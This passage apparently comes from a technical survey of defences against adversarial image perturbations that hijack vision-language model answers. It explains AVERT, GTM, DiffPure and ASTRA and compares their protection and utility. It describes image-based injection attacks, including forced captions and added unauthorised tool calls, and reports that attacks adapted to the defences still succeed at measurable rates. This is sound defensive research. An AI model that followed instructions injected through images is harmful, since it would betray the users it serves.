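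Nguyen and colleagues looked for such a shared shift in attacks for which they had the clean originals. They averaged the change in value over all the image tokens and removed that one direction. This stopped 90 per cent of attacks modelled on the Manipulation Attack and 54 per cent of those modelled on Bailey and colleagues' work. Removing a random direction stopped about 8 per cent.

This is compatible with GTM's finding that a few tokens matter most, because an attack could depend both on a shift shared by all the tokens and on a few tokens that strongly affect the first word. Each experiment shows only that removing one of these is often enough to stop the attack.

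In ordinary use the defender has no clean original to compare with. AVERT instead uses statistics from 273 clean images, including photographs, documents, charts and geometry diagrams. For each head it calculates

w = B⁻¹(μ − μ̄),

where μ is the head's average output for the new picture and μ̄ is the average for the clean ones. The matrix B records how large the outputs for clean pictures usually are in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which large outputs are normal. Removing w alone stopped 93 per cent of the first kind of attack and 43 per cent of the second, close to the results with the known originals.

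To deal with the remaining attacks, AVERT searches for the directions u with the highest ratio

λ(u) = uᵀCu / uᵀBu,

where C is calculated like B but from the new picture. The top of the fraction is the average squared output along u for this picture, and the bottom is the usual figure for clean pictures. If these were 12 and 3, the ratio would be 4, meaning that the picture produces four times the normal energy in that direction.

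The defence combines w with the most unusual of these directions. If W is a matrix whose columns are the resulting directions, made perpendicular and of length 1, each image token's value v becomes

v′ = v − WWᵀv.

This subtracts the part of v along the chosen directions. AVERT does this to the image tokens in every head and layer and leaves the text tokens unchanged. It doesn't need a cleaned version of the image, unlike Li and colleagues' smart-glasses defence, which pulls image tokens back towards a masked copy.

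A value vector has 128 entries in each head. AVERT removes 16 directions on Qwen2-VL, 32 on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, and 64, or half the space, on LLaVA. Since these directions also carry ordinary visual detail, Nguyen and colleagues added a gate that controls when AVERT removes them.

### Two tests of the answer

The model first answers the user's question q in the normal way. AVERT then checks how likely that same answer would be under other conditions. Let ℓₜ(q) be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token t of the answer, and let ℓₜ⊥(q) be the same figure once the unusual directions are gone. The first test measures the collapse in likelihood:

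s₁ = the average of ℓₜ(q) − ℓₜ⊥(q) over the three tokens with the largest drops.

An injected answer should become much less probable, because the model wrote it only because of the perturbation, while an uninjected answer should remain probable because it also depends on the ordinary content of the image.

The second test replaces the user's question with three unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?":

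s₂ = the average of ℓₜ(q′) − ℓₜ(q) over the first four tokens and the three unrelated questions q′.

A description of a street is a very unlikely reply to a sum, so if that description stays likely, the image is probably forcing it. AVERT flags the answer if either score reaches its threshold, and the model then writes a new answer with the unusual directions removed from the image tokens.

On Qwen2-VL the thresholds are 3.59 and −1.98. The first test flags an answer if removing the unusual directions makes its three opening tokens, on average, at least about 36 times less likely. The second flags it if those tokens keep, on average, at least about 14 per cent of their probability under the unrelated questions. One attacked picture forced a caption about zebras whatever the user asked, and both tests flagged the caption. Its scores were 5.91 and −1.79, so it became about 370 times less likely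 without the unusual directions and kept about 17 per cent of its probability under the unrelated questions.

The second test resembles earlier methods. PIP also asks an unrelated question, but examines the model's attention instead of the likelihood of its answer. For agents that read text, *MELON* (2025) repeats the run with a neutral task in place of the user's and checks which tools the agent still calls. Such tests suit attacks that produce the same output for every question. The first test is more likely to detect a self-interpreting image, which makes the model answer the user's question and add a link.

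### Purification and steering as rivals

Nguyen and colleagues compared AVERT with GTM and two older defences, DiffPure and ASTRA.

DiffPure cleans the picture before the encoder receives it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, developed it for image classifiers. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The defence first adds noise to the uploaded picture x:

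x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked pictures become statistically harder to tell apart, or at least no easier, as noise increases. Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture's content.

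DiffPure damages small print the most, because the diffusion model has to guess the detail that the noise covered. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for the total price of two bottles of wine. The undefended model correctly answers $249.98, but after DiffPure it answers $233.98. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that DiffPure did worse on questions about text than a defence based on JPEG compression.

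ASTRA, from Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, uses activation steering against jailbreaks. The researchers masked image tokens in 16 attacked pictures at random and worked out which tokens contributed most to a harmful answer. They recorded the hidden state with and without those tokens and averaged the differences into a steering vector v. As the model writes each new token, the defence changes its hidden state h to

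h′ = h − α · max(‖h‖ cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · v/‖v‖.

Here α sets the strength and h₀ is the average hidden state over many inputs. If h extends no further along v than h₀ does, the middle term is zero and h is unchanged.

The comparison used the attacks of Bailey and colleagues, the Manipulation Attack, self-interpreting images and an attack that adds unauthorised tool calls to a normal reply. The attackers had the model's weights but did not know about the defence. The first figure in each cell of the table is the average success rate of the four attacks. The second is the model's utility on clean inputs over 13 standard tests, as a percentage of the undefended model's.

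| Model | No defence | DiffPure | ASTRA | GTM | AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 68.5 | 81.4 / 100.5 | 1.8 / 90.4 | 0.6 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 67.5 | 81.6 / 101.8 | 0.6 / 91.2 | 0.2 / 98.0 |
| LLaVA | 90.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 89.3 | 1.9 / 73.9 | 0.1 / 80.3 | 0.1 / 96.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8 / 100 | 0.0 / 69.1 | 22.9 / 97.4 | 0.1 / 95.4 | 0.3 / 98.5 |

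AVERT lowered the average attack success rate from between 86 and 90 per cent to at most 0.6 per cent, and kept at least 96 per cent of utility. It stopped about as many attacks as GTM but did less damage to the model's normal answers. On questions about documents, Qwen2-VL scored 93.3 without a defence, 92.6 with AVERT, 85.0 with GTM and 14.0 with DiffPure. DiffPure did far less harm when the model only had to count objects, lowering the score from 82.5 to 81.3.

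ASTRA gave the two Qwen models almost no protection against injections, although in its developers' tests at 16/255 it had reduced jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL from 67 to 6 per cent. A single direction fixed in advance may work better against harmful answers, which have something in common, than against injections with unrelated goals.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents CARE, another jailbreak defence, which removes a fixed set of directions from every input. In the AVERT tests, CARE stopped all the attacks, but the models kept only 5 to 56 per cent of their utility.

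To rank the defences, Nguyen and colleagues combine protection and utility in one score,

F = 2PU / (P + U),

where P is the percentage of attacks stopped and U the percentage of utility kept. For AVERT on Qwen2-VL, P is 100 − 0.6 = 99.4 and U is 98.0, so

F = (2 × 99.4 × 98.0) / (99.4 + 98.0) ≈ 98.7.

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two figures. DiffPure scores 81.3 on the same model despite stopping every attack. GTM scores 94.1 and ASTRA scores 31.4. AVERT has the highest score on all four models.

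The score gives equal weight to a percentage point of protection and one of utility, which may not suit a particular product. An agent that can send money needs protection more than an app that captions photographs. The utility figure can also mislead because it averages ratios. LLaVA scored only 3.0 on questions about documents without a defence, so a fall to 1.4 with DiffPure counts as a loss of more than half, although the model could hardly do the task anyway. The average can also hide losses on individual tests. For example, AVERT lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on a test of reading text from 86.1 to 76.8.

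### Whether the user gets an answer

Removing the attacker's text does not guarantee a correct reply. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded without a defence and asked a language model to judge whether the defended answer served the user. With AVERT, 60 to 70 per cent of answers were judged to do so, depending on the defended model, with an average of 64 per cent. The average was 63 per cent for GTM and 76 per cent for DiffPure.

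DiffPure's lead came mostly from questions about objects that were not in the picture. One user asked about the breed of a dog in a photograph of a baseball player. After DiffPure, the model replied that there was no dog, as it did for the clean photograph. With AVERT it answered Dachshund, and with GTM it answered Dalmatian. Both defences had removed the injected text but left other effects of the perturbation.

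### When almost every flag is a false alarm

On the data used to develop AVERT, the gate flagged 99.5 per cent of successful injections and 5.2 per cent of clean answers. Suppose that a service processes 100,000 pictures, that one in 1,000 carries an attack, and that every attack would succeed without a defence. The gate then flags about 99.5 of the 100 attacks and 0.052 × 99,900 ≈ 5,195 clean answers. The share of flags that are real is

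99.5 / (99.5 + 5,195) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 per cent. If attacks were ten times rarer, it would be about 0.2 per cent.

A service that refused every flagged request would turn away more than 5,000 honest users to stop 100 attacks. AVERT instead gives those users a second answer, based on somewhat less visual information. Many of these answers will still be good, so a model can lose only 2 per cent of its utility even though the gate flags about 5 per cent of clean answers. The loss is greatest for open-ended questions, because the gate flags long answers more often.

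The second answer has a disadvantage for the few users who really are under attack. They see an invented dog instead of a refusal that would alert them to the problem. A company could log the flags for its security staff, but at the rate assumed here, about 98 per cent of the entries would be false alarms.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. When Nguyen and colleagues set the thresholds on Qwen2-VL to flag at most 0.25 per cent of clean development answers, the defence stopped only 79 per cent of the Manipulation Attack's attempts. When they raised that limit to 30 per cent, the defence stopped almost all of them, but utility on MM-Vet fell to 82.5 per cent.

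The tests also take time because AVERT scores every answer several times, including those it leaves unchanged. On Qwen2-VL, the average time per input rose from 2.00 to 4.25 seconds, compared with 2.37 for GTM and 13.66 for DiffPure. These inputs included many attacks, so an ordinary service would need fewer second answers. As with the last check in ARGUS, a service would have to hold back each answer until the tests finish.

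### Results against attackers who adapt

Nguyen and colleagues also tested AVERT on Qwen2-VL against attackers who had full knowledge of the defence and could change each colour value by up to 16/255. The attackers used two strategies, and for each they made some images to work with any question and others for one known question. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Strategy and type of image | Without defence | With AVERT |
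|---|---|---|
| First strategy, any question | 84.4 | 25.8 |
| First strategy, one question | 75.0 | 22.9 |
| Second strategy, any question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second strategy, one question | 16.7 | 14.6 |

Attackers who knew about AVERT succeeded between 0 and 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 0.6 per cent for attackers who did not. The 0 per cent result does not show that AVERT works, because those images also failed on the undefended model. Of the 48 images in the last row, eight worked without AVERT and seven worked with it.

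The researchers conclude that attackers face a trade-off, since images that escape detection lose most of their effectiveness. Their results fit this, but a success rate of about one in four would be enough for an attacker who can post an image where many people's assistants will open it. The any-question rows also used only 12 images, and a better attack might avoid the trade-off.

GTM weakened similarly in its developers' adaptive tests, which used jailbreaks. With changes of about 32 brightness steps, ordinary attacks succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 19 per cent of the time. With about 64 steps, the success rate rose from zero for ordinary attacks to as much as 32 per cent for adaptive ones. The goals and limits differed from those in the AVERT tests, so the figures do not show which defence is harder to defeat.

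ASTRA did worse on Qwen2-VL, where adapted jailbreaks succeeded in 58 to 69 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 to 76 per cent for ordinary jailbreaks on the undefended model. Wang and colleagues describe the protection as robust in most cases, which better fits their results on MiniGPT-4, where the rates were 14 to 25 per cent.

DiffPure's perfect record in the main comparison does not show how it would perform against adaptive attacks either. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) tested several purification methods on classifiers of very small pictures. A classifier protected by DiffPure labelled 51 per cent of pictures correctly under one adaptive attack, and one protected by a version of DiffPure labelled none correctly under another. They were promoting their own purification method, which held up much better, and their second test used only 64 pictures at a time. Still, a defence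 that can fail completely on a classifier should not count as safe for a vision-language model until someone has tried the same kind of attack there.

AVERT, GTM and ASTRA each report adaptive attacks designed by the defence's own developers. Outside teams may find more effective attacks, as they did against defences for image classifiers.

### Small open models and perturbed pictures

The four models in the main AVERT comparison are open and have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but only against the attacks of Bailey and colleagues. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 95 per cent to 1.7 per cent with AVERT and 10.8 per cent with GTM. In one of the 12 settings, with changes of up to 64/255, 20 per cent of attacks still succeeded against AVERT.

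Like ARGUS, both defences need access to the model's internals. AVERT also needs clean images and questions for each model to set its statistics and thresholds. Neither study included audio.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to perturbations that force part of an answer, and they did not test jailbreaks or instructions written in readable text. AVERT removes directions that are rare in clean pictures, but its clean pictures include signs, documents and charts. A printed instruction may therefore look normal and remain legible after the unusual directions are removed. The unrelated questions might catch an instruction that makes the model give the same reply to everything, but they would be less likely to catch one that adds a tool call to an otherwise proper answer.

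GTM might happen to mask the tokens that contain a written instruction if those tokens influence the first word strongly enough. But on an invoice or form, the most influential tokens could equally contain the figure the user asked about.
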